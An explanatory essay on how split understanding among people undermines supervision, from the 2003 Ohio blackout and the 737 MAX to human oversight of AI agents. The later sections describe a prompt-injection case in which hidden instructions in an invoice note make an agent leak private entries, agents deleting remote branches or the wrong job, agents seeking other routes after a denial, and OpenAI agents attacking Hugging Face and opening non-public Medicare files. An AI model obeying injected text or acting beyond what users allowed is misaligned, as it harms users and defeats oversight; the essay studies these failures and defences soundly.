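FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, had this problem with trees near its power lines. Its staff flew over each transmission line twice a year to look for trees growing too close, and its crews cleared the ground beneath the lines every five years. Notes from the flights in 2001 and 2002 recorded many trees that needed cutting, while those from spring 2003 recorded fewer. But it is hard to judge from the air how far a treetop is below a wire. In August 2003, three of the company's main lines touched trees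 within 40 minutes. The managers' information was months old and lacked the measurement they needed, the distance between the treetops and the wires. The industry body that set reliability standards had no rule on clearance, so nobody above the company required that measurement either.

People at a higher level can also misjudge the effects of their own instructions. Lintern and Kugler give an example in *Management by Hierarchical Control versus Mindfulness*. After the American railways Union Pacific and Southern Pacific merged in 1996, managers imposed new operating procedures to improve efficiency without understanding the details of the work. The procedures disrupted operations and appear to have led to several accidents.

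Lintern and Kugler use such cases to criticise Leveson's emphasis on enforcing constraints. A manager who has identified a hazard may still not know which control will remove it, and a new control can create another hazard. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors with strong locks to keep attackers out. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used the lock to keep his captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain.

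Lintern and Kugler would add what the organisational theorists Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe call mindfulness, a habit of looking for signs that one's expectations are wrong and deferring to whoever knows the work best. Mindfulness would help with hazards that no analysis has listed, but it doesn't replace the loops, because an alert railway worker who spots a dangerous procedure still has to reach somebody who can change it. Lintern and Kugler admit they don't know how to motivate a complacent organisation to change.

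### Why everyone waits

Leveson gives four conditions for controlling anything, taken from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. The controller needs a goal, a way to act, a model of the process and a way to observe its state. A single thermostat meets all four. In an organisation, one person may have the evidence, another may understand what it means, a third may have the authority to act, and a fourth may operate the controls.

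Busby, Hughes and colleagues (2001), in *Distributed Cognition and Human Factors Failures in Operating and Design Processes*, describe an offshore accident in which investigators implicated a failed hose in an undersea explosion, a gas release and a fire. The hoses had probably outlasted their useful lives, which nobody had specified. Working out when to replace them required knowing both what they could withstand, which the designers understood, and how roughly they were being used, which the operators knew.

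The designer could specify a service life for the hose, but Busby and colleagues point out that operators who have a replacement date may stop inspecting the hose, even if they use it in harsher conditions than the designer expected. If the designer instead leaves inspection to the operators, they may not have time for it. The project was only four months old and relied on other people's accident investigations, so it is better evidence that such gaps exist than of how common they are.

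Splitting the four conditions among people can also delay or block warnings. If a warning must pass through three handovers and each succeeds nine times in ten, it gets through only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time. If each handover takes ten minutes, a warning that does get through arrives half an hour late.

A warning can stall even when nobody is lazy or careless. An operator who gets no new instructions may conclude that her manager isn't worried. The manager, hearing nothing from the operator, concludes that she has no problem to report. Each takes the other's silence as evidence, although neither has checked anything.

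Psychologists have studied a related effect among strangers. In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom with someone who then seemed to have a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of the students who believed that only they could hear it sought help, compared with 31% of those who believed four other people could hear it too.

The drop matters less than it seems to if anyone can help. If five people each had an independent 31% chance of seeking help, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, almost the same as for one person alone. In an organisation, however, only one person may have both the authority and the means to act. If that person assumes that somebody else is dealing with the problem, everyone else's concern may achieve nothing. Clear duties should make the effect weaker among colleagues than among strangers on an intercom,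 but duties strengthen it when each person can point to one that seems to belong to somebody else.

### When different pictures do no harm

People who share a system should usually understand it differently. A power grid's operators don't need to know how the control room's servers store data, and the computer staff don't need to know the voltage in Cleveland. The work goes well because each person knows what their own job requires, as with the compatible awareness of the fire crew and its commander.

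The differences become dangerous under narrower conditions:

1. One person's decision depends on something that another person knows, does or assumes.
2. On that point their pictures conflict, or each leaves it to the other.
3. Nothing will reveal the mismatch before somebody has to act.

Mental models are fragmented when they meet these conditions. In the control room, both the operators and the computer staff need to know whether the alarms are working. If the operators assume the computer staff will tell them when the alarms fail, and the computer staff assume the operators will notice, each group's understanding will seem correct to its members.

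The second condition can be hard to spot, because two people may have the same facts. In *The breakdown of coordinated decision making in distributed systems*, Bearman, Paletz and colleagues studied reports of breakdowns between pilots and air traffic controllers, and transcripts from the Apollo 13 mission. They classed the underlying mismatches as operational, informational or evaluative, which roughly means that people differed in what they were doing, what information they had or how they judged it. The evaluative mismatches were significantly harder to resolve. This makes sense, because telling a pilot a fact can fill a gap in information, but it won't help if the pilot already knows the fact and thinks it unimportant.

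Documents and physical safeguards don't always give people the same understanding of a system. Busby and colleagues describe an oil spill after a blowout in which somebody had installed both a shutdown valve and a blowout preventer incorrectly. Designers can shape a part so that it fits only one way round, but Busby and colleagues also came across people who destroyed such features because they were sure the part should go the other way.

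### The blackout of 14 August 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, a blackout spread from Ohio across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force estimated in *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003) that about 50 million people were in the affected area and that 61,800 megawatts (MW) of load were lost.

When a transmission line disconnects, or "trips", its power shifts at once to other lines. Those lines heat up and sag, and may trip as well. Operators therefore try to run the grid so that it could lose any one line or generator without overloading the rest. After a loss, they have 30 minutes to restore that margin.

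FirstEnergy's operators ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron, and American Electric Power (AEP) ran a neighbouring part. Two regional coordinators watched over a wider area, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) for FirstEnergy and PJM for AEP. Investigators used recorded phone calls and computer logs to reconstruct who knew what.

| Time (pm) | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
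| 12:15 | MISO's main analysis tool stopped giving valid results | MISO's analyst, who fixed it by about 1:07 but forgot to switch its automatic runs back on |
| 2:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software froze | Apparently nobody |
| 2:27 | The Star–South Canton line touched a tree, tripped and reconnected | AEP, which phoned FirstEnergy at 2:32 |
| 2:41 and 2:54 | The server running the alarms failed, then its backup | FirstEnergy's computer staff, who did not tell the operators |
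| 3:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line hit a tree and tripped | Neither FirstEnergy's operators nor MISO's |
| 3:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line hit a tree and tripped | A tree-trimming crew saw it. MISO saw an overload and phoned FirstEnergy at 3:36 |
| 3:41 | Star–South Canton tripped for good | AEP, which told FirstEnergy at 3:45 |
| 3:42 | An operator told the computer staff that his screens weren't updating | The computer staff, who learned only now that the alarms had failed |
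| 4:05 | The Sammis–Star line tripped, and the blackout began to spread | |

One operator's log has an entry about the loss of alarms at 2:14, but investigators couldn't tell whether he wrote it then or added it later. There is no sign that he mentioned it to anyone.

All three conditions for fragmentation were present when FirstEnergy's alarm software froze. The operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was normal. The computer staff restarted the main server at 3:08, and its start-up checks showed everything running, so they believed they had fixed the problem. The alarm software was still frozen, but they did not ask the operators whether alarms were coming in. FirstEnergy also had no alarm to warn that the alarm system itself had failed.

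MISO had trouble because it received no automatic updates about a line in southern Ohio, which was in the territory of another organisation, PJM. MISO's tool, called a state estimator, combined measurements from across the region with a model of which lines were in service. When MISO restarted the automatic runs at about 2:40, the tool failed again because the Ohio line had tripped and the model still counted it as working. An engineer suspected the right line at 3:09, but an operator mistakenly told him that it was in service. They worked on that assumption for about 20 more minutes before phoning PJM. The tool produced a valid analysis at 3:41, by which time FirstEnergy had lost, or was losing, its third main line.

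### Why the operators discounted the calls

FirstEnergy's operators received repeated warnings by phone. When AEP called about the Star–South Canton line at 2:32, the operators replied that they had seen nothing at their end. AEP called again at 3:19 with confirmation from its equipment, and an operator repeated that he had no alarms and so saw no problem. His mistaken answer led AEP's staff to doubt some of their own evidence, which was correct. A minute later they decided to treat it as a "fluke" and look for another explanation.

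It was reasonable to doubt the first call. Suppose that 98% of such reports are right, and that a control room's alarms stay silent for 1.5% of genuine trips, because they either miss the trip or have stopped working. Out of 10,000 reports, the alarms will be silent for 147 of the 9,800 genuine ones and all 200 mistaken ones. If an operator gets one report and no alarm, the report is therefore slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

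A second, independent report raises the chance that the line really tripped from 42% to 97%, because it would confirm about 144 of the 147 correct reports but only four of the 200 mistaken ones. These figures are made up, but whenever callers are reasonably reliable, silence from the alarms can outweigh one report but hardly ever several.

By 3:45 FirstEnergy had heard from AEP, MISO, a control centre in Pennsylvania, two power stations and the tree-trimming crew. An operator at the Perry nuclear plant, where the voltage was spiking, called three times and said at 3:46, "We ain't going to be here much longer." The callers described different symptoms in different places, which made it harder to see a common cause. The tree-trimming crew named the wrong line, which the operators could see was still carrying power.

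The operators also rarely passed these clues to each other. The person in charge of voltages sat across the hall from those handling the lines, and they kept separate handwritten logs. The room had no wall map of the grid, and nobody had trained in a simulator for a major emergency. Each operator had received a few odd reports, so they could still believe, as one put it, that this was "somebody else's problem". As late as 3:56, they thought AEP must have lost something important.

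Like the positions on the Royal Majesty's chart, these recordings show what people believed before anyone knew the outcome.

### What was still possible, and until when

The 3:05 failure left the grid unable to survive certain further losses. Under the rules, operators had until 3:35 to restore the margin, but the next line tripped after only 26 minutes. An operator who had known about the failure and followed the rules might still have lost that line.

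The more useful option was load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to protect the rest. Investigators' modelling suggested that shedding 500 to 1,000 MW around Cleveland and Akron before 3:41 would have kept the Sammis–Star line from tripping. After 3:41 the amount needed grew quickly. The investigators concluded that shedding 1,500 MW at any time before Sammis–Star tripped, a few seconds before 4:06, could have averted the blackout. Those 1,500 MW were more than a fifth of the area's peak load for the year, but only about 2.4% of the load eventually lost.

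The operators had less time than this suggests. FirstEnergy had no automatic load shedding and could disconnect few customers by remote control. Its plan relied on sending people out to operate switches. At about 3:45, FirstEnergy's shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system. The investigators wrote elsewhere that by 3:46 it may already have been too late for a large cut in load to make a difference. The operators had much better chances in the hour before that, but they believed then that their grid was fine.

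Others saw the danger but could do little about it. At 3:35 AEP asked PJM to relieve the Star–South Canton line by cancelling 350 MW of power sales between companies. Such requests were usually for 25 to 50 MW, so PJM's staff tried to confirm why AEP wanted so much, and the line tripped before they finished. The request would have had little effect anyway, because most of the power on the line was going to local customers. Only a large cut in power use in the Cleveland area would have helped, and FirstEnergy was best placed to make it.

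Industry rules gave coordinators such as MISO the authority and responsibility to order load shedding in an emergency, but investigators found that MISO's authority and responsibility were unclear. Formal authority is of little use to a person who isn't sure it covers the emergency he faces. The investigators also found that MISO lacked a clear view of FirstEnergy's grid.

Better awareness wouldn't have removed the underlying causes. The first three lines tripped while loaded within their emergency ratings, the first at only 44%, because FirstEnergy had let trees grow into them. The company also hadn't studied how little margin its grid had. But its operators could have limited the damage if the computer staff had asked them at 3:08 whether the alarms were working again.

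### The Boeing 737 MAX

In Ohio, the people who needed to talk were mostly at the same level. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show how people at different levels, from the designer through the regulator to the pilot, can understand the same system differently.

Boeing's engineers first intended MCAS, the software that pushed the aircraft's nose down, for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. This version needed signals from two kinds of sensor and could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6° at a time. During development, the engineers extended MCAS to low speeds. The final version could repeatedly move the tail by up to 2.5° and relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor.

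Boeing also assumed that if MCAS acted by mistake, the crew would recognise a familiar fault called runaway stabiliser, in which the tail moves without a command, and respond in about four seconds. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other warnings that a failed sensor would set off. On both accident flights, the crews had to deal with a shaking control column and disagreeing speed and altitude readings while MCAS was pushing the nose down.

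Groups within the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also understood MCAS differently. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group that decided how much training pilots would need. That group believed MCAS still worked only in unusual high-speed flight. It agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual and did not require simulator training. Other Boeing staff had described MCAS's wider role to the FAA group that judged the aircraft's airworthiness. In 2022, a jury acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud.

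The designers relied on the pilots to step in, the regulators relied on Boeing to say what the pilots would face, and the pilots relied on a manual that didn't mention MCAS. Boeing needed feedback from ordinary crews to check its assumption about the four seconds, but they couldn't give any because they didn't know the system existed.

Crews could also lose information between flights. On 28 October 2018, the day before the first crash, different pilots flew the same Lion Air aircraft and had the same problem. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit helped them switch off power to the tail's motor, and they landed safely. Their written report mentioned the disagreeing instruments but not the shaking column or the switches, so the next morning's crew didn't know that switching off the power had worked.

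Fragmentation explains the second crash less well. In November 2018, within two weeks of the first crash, the FAA had ordered airlines to remind pilots of the runaway stabiliser procedure, and Boeing had told airlines about MCAS. In December the FAA estimated that the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. FAA officials then had the evidence, a fair understanding of it and the authority to ground the aircraft. They judged that the reminder would keep the risk acceptable until Boeing changed the software. In March 2019 the Ethiopian Airlines crew cut power to the stabiliser's motor, as the procedure required, but they couldn't move the stabiliser by hand, and the aircraft crashed. The FAA had misjudged how much a written procedure could do, and regulators who all understood the system in the same way could have made the same mistake.

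### A false intelligence report in 2026

People can also share a false picture and act on it together. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN on 18 September that the US military had planned an operation against a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report had claimed that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

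The account relies on unnamed sources. Four told CNN that the military had been preparing to intercept the ship, according to the summary in Novosti's *Umalo da izbije rat SAD i Kine*. Two said armed personnel were getting ready to board it and aircraft were already in the air. One source called the report "entirely false" and gave the opinion that it had "almost started a war". US Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

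According to these sources, an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* says military decision-makers are used to treating such reports as reliable. Officials examined the report more closely only shortly before the operation, when they discovered how the analyst had produced it.

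CNN couldn't determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that CNN's account doesn't explain exactly how the analyst used AI to reach the conclusion, or how the error came to light. It's also unclear what the analyst asked, whether the chatbot expressed any doubt, and whether the underlying intelligence was ambiguous.

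Keating says the incident appears to be a textbook case of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, but the public evidence can't establish it, because nobody outside the government knows what other evidence the analyst had. The term fits the officers who planned the boarding even less well, because they apparently thought they were relying on an analyst's work rather than on AI.

Fragmentation describes their position better, because the analyst knew that a chatbot had identified the cargo, while the officers relied on that identification without knowing where it came from. The second use of AI probably made the gap worse, because a rough note with a chatbot's answer pasted in would have looked like something to check. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that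 bad intelligence officers have always failed to pass on the uncertainty in their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the data came from.

A common rule might not have closed the gap. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI systems and that there is no single standard for checking their output. Novosti reports that several sources also said AI was increasing the pressure on analysts to work faster, and that one said this was not the only such error, but it gives no figures for either claim.

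The outcome was better than in Ohio because somebody checked in time. Organisations can tolerate more confusion when the last step is easy to halt. Here, an officer who asked where the claim came from could stop the operation with a phone call, whereas an operator in Cleveland at 3:50 had to disconnect a large part of the city.

### Would one shared picture solve the problem?

A common response to such failures is to give everyone the same information. This would have helped in FirstEnergy's control room. A shared log could have let the operators see the odd phone calls each of them had received, and a wall map that worked independently of the frozen software might have shown them which lines were out. A full account of the previous flight would also have helped the Lion Air crew.

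But much of the data in Ohio was already shared. While FirstEnergy's alarms were frozen, its computers kept sending accurate measurements to MISO, AEP and PJM. MISO received the signal that the Harding–Chamberlin line had disconnected at 3:05. The signal showed that certain switches had changed position, and an operator had to look up which line they belonged to. MISO's staff discovered that the line was out only when they read the log that evening. They had needed someone to tell them that FirstEnergy had lost a main line and could not safely lose another.

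Sharing more information can make this worse. Suppose five control rooms each produce 12 notices an hour, and each notice takes a minute to read and understand. An operator who receives only her own room's notices spends 12 minutes an hour on them. If she receives notices from all five rooms, she spends the whole hour reading and has no time to run the grid. A filter would help, but its designer must know in advance which of the other rooms' notices will matter to her.

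A common picture can also remove independent checks. Three offices might each misidentify a ship's cargo one time in ten. All three will be wrong together once in 1,000 cases if they use separate evidence and their errors are unrelated, but once in ten if they all accept the same report. A commander who hears the three offices agree may feel equally confident in both situations. Adding more offices that accept the same report doesn't make the shared error less likely.

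On the afternoon of the blackout, disagreement between organisations was often the best available evidence of a problem. AEP's records conflicted with FirstEnergy's silent alarms because they came from different equipment. If AEP had been watching a display built from FirstEnergy's alarms, it would have seen nothing wrong at 2:27 and would not have called. At 3:48, PJM and MISO noticed that their figures for the flow on the Sammis–Star line didn't match, so they at least knew that one of their pictures was wrong. A single merged figure would have hidden the mismatch. But when organisations keep separate pictures, somebody has to notice the conflict and find time to resolve it.

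People who share the same information can still disagree about what it means. Bearman and colleagues suspect that giving pilots more information and responsibility may increase evaluative mismatches with controllers, which are the hardest kind to resolve. A pilot who can see the surrounding traffic can form her own opinion of an instruction that she would once have simply followed. She may catch a controller's error, or lose seconds arguing with a correct instruction.

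It therefore makes more sense to share what people need at the points where they depend on each other, and to keep the sources of evidence separate. The officers planning to board the ship needed to know that a chatbot had identified the cargo and whether anyone had confirmed it independently, but they didn't need the analyst's whole file. FirstEnergy's operators, computer staff and regional coordinator could have kept using different screens, provided that all of them showed the time of the last valid alarm. At 3:00 that afternoon, the screens would have shown 2:14, and somebody might have asked why there had been no valid alarm since then.

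## What changes when the supervised system is an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, such as searching a mailbox, editing files or running programs. The user sets a goal and the agent chooses the steps, though many agents ask for permission before a step that could do harm. The user is therefore doing supervisory control, usually without training in it.

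*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the totals. One supplier's note contains hidden instructions, which lead the agent to copy the individual invoice entries into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has already approved this auditor and this tool, and the file name looks ordinary. If she approves the request, the auditor receives the individual entries she wanted to keep private.

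Designers can help a control-room operator by building the plant display around the conservation of water and energy. The user of an AI agent lacks this help because no physical law limits what the agent may do with a folder of invoices. The relevant limits are the user's wishes, her company's rules and the software's permissions, and she may never have written her wishes down.

The failures are also less familiar. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples based on Anthropic's internal log of agent incidents. One user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a program's code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only the copies on his own machine. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody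 else. An ordinary fault alarm would not have detected either error, because no component had broken.

The person supervising an AI agent is also its user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that she is trying to get her own work done while judging whether each step is safe. The agent produces plans, commands and drafts faster than she can review them, and every interruption takes up her time. She may also have delegated the task because she couldn't do it herself.

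### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell and Ghosh, of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and Passi, of the research institute Data & Society, argue that current AI agents weaken the abilities people need to supervise them. Users who constantly receive approval requests stop reading them closely. They also get less practice at the underlying work, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators, so they become less able to judge the agent's output and rely more on the agent's summary of it.

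Mitchell and colleagues describe a step that was absent from the plants Bainbridge wrote about. Companies train and evaluate language models partly on how users respond to them. If tired users quickly approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, and the company counts those approvals as successes, training will favour such plans over ones that invite scrutiny, even if nobody intends it to.

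This position paper draws on other people's research and contains no new measurements. The evidence that users take shortcuts is fairly good. The evidence for lost skill comes largely from other kinds of work, such as colonoscopy in the Polish study. The training loop is a hypothesis, which the paper labels "potential". To test the central claim, researchers would have to spend months following people who supervise agents, checking how many errors they catch and comparing them with similar people who don't use agents.

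The paper's proposals would make part of that test possible. One is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the supervisor notices. Others would have developers:

- ask users to record their own view before they see the agent's
- group related actions into a single review
- save approvals for decisions that need human judgement

Employers would schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them practise without AI, and choose reviewers who don't gain from approving the work. Mitchell and colleagues accept that tracking how carefully people review is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems designed to make them think harder.

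Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. One is that users will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The difference between results and actions is important. The speed of change is a weaker argument, because it also means that we may learn little about next year's agents from studies of last year's.

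Mitchell and colleagues agree with critics that better explanations and fuller logs would help, but these would not solve the problem, because a tired user has to read the explanations too, and no screen design can make up for a day of uninterrupted approvals.

The last objection is that alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, will make oversight unnecessary. The reply is that nobody has shown this, and that training on human ratings passes on the raters' weaknesses. The "cancel my job" case supports the need for oversight, because the instruction was ambiguous and even a well-aligned agent would have needed to ask which job the user meant.

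### How developers supervise coding agents

Software developers have been early and heavy users of agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All used agents for work at least weekly, and most had at least seven years' programming experience. Twelve worked for Microsoft, which also employed the researchers.

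The developers did most of their supervising before and after the agent worked. Beforehand, they set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, and drafted a plan with the agent. Afterwards, they reviewed the code. They rarely watched the agent while it was working. Those who noticed trouble midway often did so from a crude sign, such as an unusually long run. One developer found that redirecting an agent that had gone wrong didn't work, and had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

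This was probably reasonable for their work, though it may look like complacency. They had split their projects into small tasks, so a mistake did little harm and they could find it at the end. The same habit would be riskier with an agent that runs for hours or takes steps that nobody can undo.

Reviewing was hard because the developers hadn't written the code, and some felt they had to reread all of it after each correction in case the agent had changed something else. The developers relied on four shortcuts: treating the agent's plan as a record of what it had done, taking passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimming, and trusting the agent on subjects they didn't know.

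Tests are the best of these shortcuts because they check what the code does rather than what the agent reports about it. They are less reliable if the agent also wrote them, since one misunderstanding can then affect both the code and the tests. Reading the agent's plan is a poor substitute for checking its work. In the invoice example, the plan could have read "send totals to the auditor" and the agent would still have attached the wrong data.

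People who read all of an agent's output may still miss its errors. One participant released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, though two agents can make the same mistake. The interviews record what experienced people said they did, so they can't measure how many errors those people missed.

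### What approval rates show

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. An earlier company figure was 93%. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. A high approval rate therefore does not by itself show approval fatigue, in which users who face too many requests stop paying attention to what they approve, though people often cite it as evidence.

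Testing whether people stop a dangerous command is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, the study changed the text of a permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in the session and about 5% when testers had already seen 50 or more prompts.

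The testers weren't working on their own projects, and developers whose own files were at stake might have read more carefully. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to click from the start. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check that it sells as part of the product. These are good reasons to doubt the exact figures, but the distortion would have to be enormous for the testers' supervision to have been adequate.

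Smaller studies suggest why so few people refuse. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with the user's review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompts had told them too little. The paper collected reports of problems, so these numbers don't show how often unsupervised agents cause them.

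*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people can also approve an agent's actions repeatedly out of habit or a need to keep moving. A company that reads a rising approval rate as growing trust could therefore be wrong.

The content of the prompt also seems to matter. Claude Code's users rejected 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of plans. This shows that people are still willing to disagree with the agent when they have something they can judge. It doesn't prove that they are better at catching danger in plans, since they may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

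### Seeing a log and being able to act on it

An agent's command log and its reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a task, are both raw state. The trace may not reflect what drove the agent's actions. The user's options include pausing the agent, undoing a step, narrowing its permissions and previewing what a step will change.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between an information loop and a control loop. A colleague copied on every email is "in the loop" for information, but nobody expects her to act. A person in a control loop sends back instructions that change what the machine does. The paper argues that people use "human in the loop" to make AI systems sound safe without explaining what the human can do. This argument is about language, but it suggests a useful way to test an agent's screen, by asking what the user could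 do about each item on it.

Many permission prompts don't show users what will happen if they approve or refuse. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which compares approval designs, found that most prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line. The command "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

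Some newer designs limit the damage a careless click can do. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a tool called ConLeash, in which "Always Allow" applies only within a boundary, such as one folder or one company's email addresses. Sixteen people tried it on nine tasks and granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they did with ordinary prompts. People often click "Always Allow" without reading, so making that click safer is more promising than asking them to read more. However, the result covers only the permissions people chose, so it doesn't show how many harmful actions the boundaries stopped.

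Boundaries also can't express everything the user wants. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than the participants had asked. Agents also look for another way to reach the same goal when a user denies a request. That is helpful if the user objected to the particular command, but not if she objected to its purpose.

### Undoing what an agent has done

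An "undo" button can suggest that an action is reversible when it isn't, because some actions have effects outside the software. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, a system that marks each of an agent's actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible.

Suppose a user asks an agent to postpone a briefing by a day, and the agent moves the calendar entry and announces the change. If she changes her mind, she can move the entry back. She can't take back the announcement, but she can send a correction. If the agent also cancelled a non-refundable flight, she may not get the money back. TaskVM lets her list in advance what should change and what must stay the same, in this case the flight booking. A separate program then checks the applications' screens against both lists, so she doesn't have to rely on the agent's report that it has finished. Before she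 rolls back the work, a preview shows which steps the system can restore.

In one test, 37 people compared TaskVM with a chat interface while the system replayed the same recorded work. With TaskVM, they felt more able to recover from errors and trusted the agent more, even though it had performed identically in both conditions. The extra trust is justified only if people can actually recover from more errors with TaskVM, and their ratings don't show that they can. In a follow-up, 14 of them gave a live agent their own tasks and used the recovery controls.

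### Previewing consequences

Hossain and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when the approval screen states what a step will do. For the invoice example, their screen shows the user her original instruction and a note that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. She still has to decide whether this breaks her instruction.

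They assigned 80 volunteers to four kinds of approval screen, 20 to each. Every participant judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
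| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further, but this is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, people's rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence screen than with the log (95% credible interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher). When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each screen. A log is hardest to follow in those cases, so a good summary should have helped most there.

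Real users would also see far fewer unsafe requests than the participants did. Suppose ten requests in 1,000 are unsafe. At the rates in the experiment, people with the consequence screen would stop between seven and eight of the ten and wrongly refuse about 140 of the 990 safe ones. At 33 seconds each, the 1,000 requests would take about nine hours. Few people would stay that careful for that long, so the experiment is better evidence about which screen to use for an occasional important decision than about how to supervise an agent all day.

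The consequence screen needs a program that tracks where the contents of each file came from. If the agent uses files A and B to write file C, the program applies this rule:

history of C ⊇ history of A ∪ history of B

C inherits everything in the histories of A and B. The rule is cautious because it counts all of A's history even if the agent used only a small part of A. It works much like a conservation law in a plant display, since it applies whatever the agent was trying to do. But it covers only what the program can observe, whereas conservation of mass holds for water even where there is no meter.

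### Two incidents in 2026

An approval screen doesn't help people who don't know there is a decision to make. OpenAI learned only afterwards what its agents had done in two incidents in 2026. One involved Hugging Face and the other a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

| Date | What happened | What this meant for who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on the Medicare portal | OpenAI did not know |
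| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI had not yet connected its agents with the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The public knew of the attack, but not that OpenAI's agents were behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents | OpenAI knew about Hugging Face, but still not about Medicare |
| August | OpenAI learned of the Medicare access | OpenAI knew about both |
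| 10 September | OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare access | The government had OpenAI's account |

OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it, and published a technical report in August. In the Medicare case, twelve weeks passed between the agent opening the files and OpenAI telling the government. OpenAI had known for between ten days and six weeks of that time. The dates don't show whether this was too slow, because a company needs time to establish what happened before reporting it.

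Understanding was split between organisations, as in the Ohio blackout. Hugging Face knew about an attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. A pause button could have stopped the agents only if someone at OpenAI had known to press it.

### Should another AI do the watching?

A second AI system might be able to check an agent's actions when people can't keep up. Since 14 August 2026, "auto mode" has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's main individual and team plans. In this mode, the system doesn't ask the user about the agent's riskier actions but has a classifier check them (here, a language model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked). The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to allow an action it should block. After three blocked actions in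 a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic used in its study of 1,053 testers, and it did no worse in long sessions. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16.

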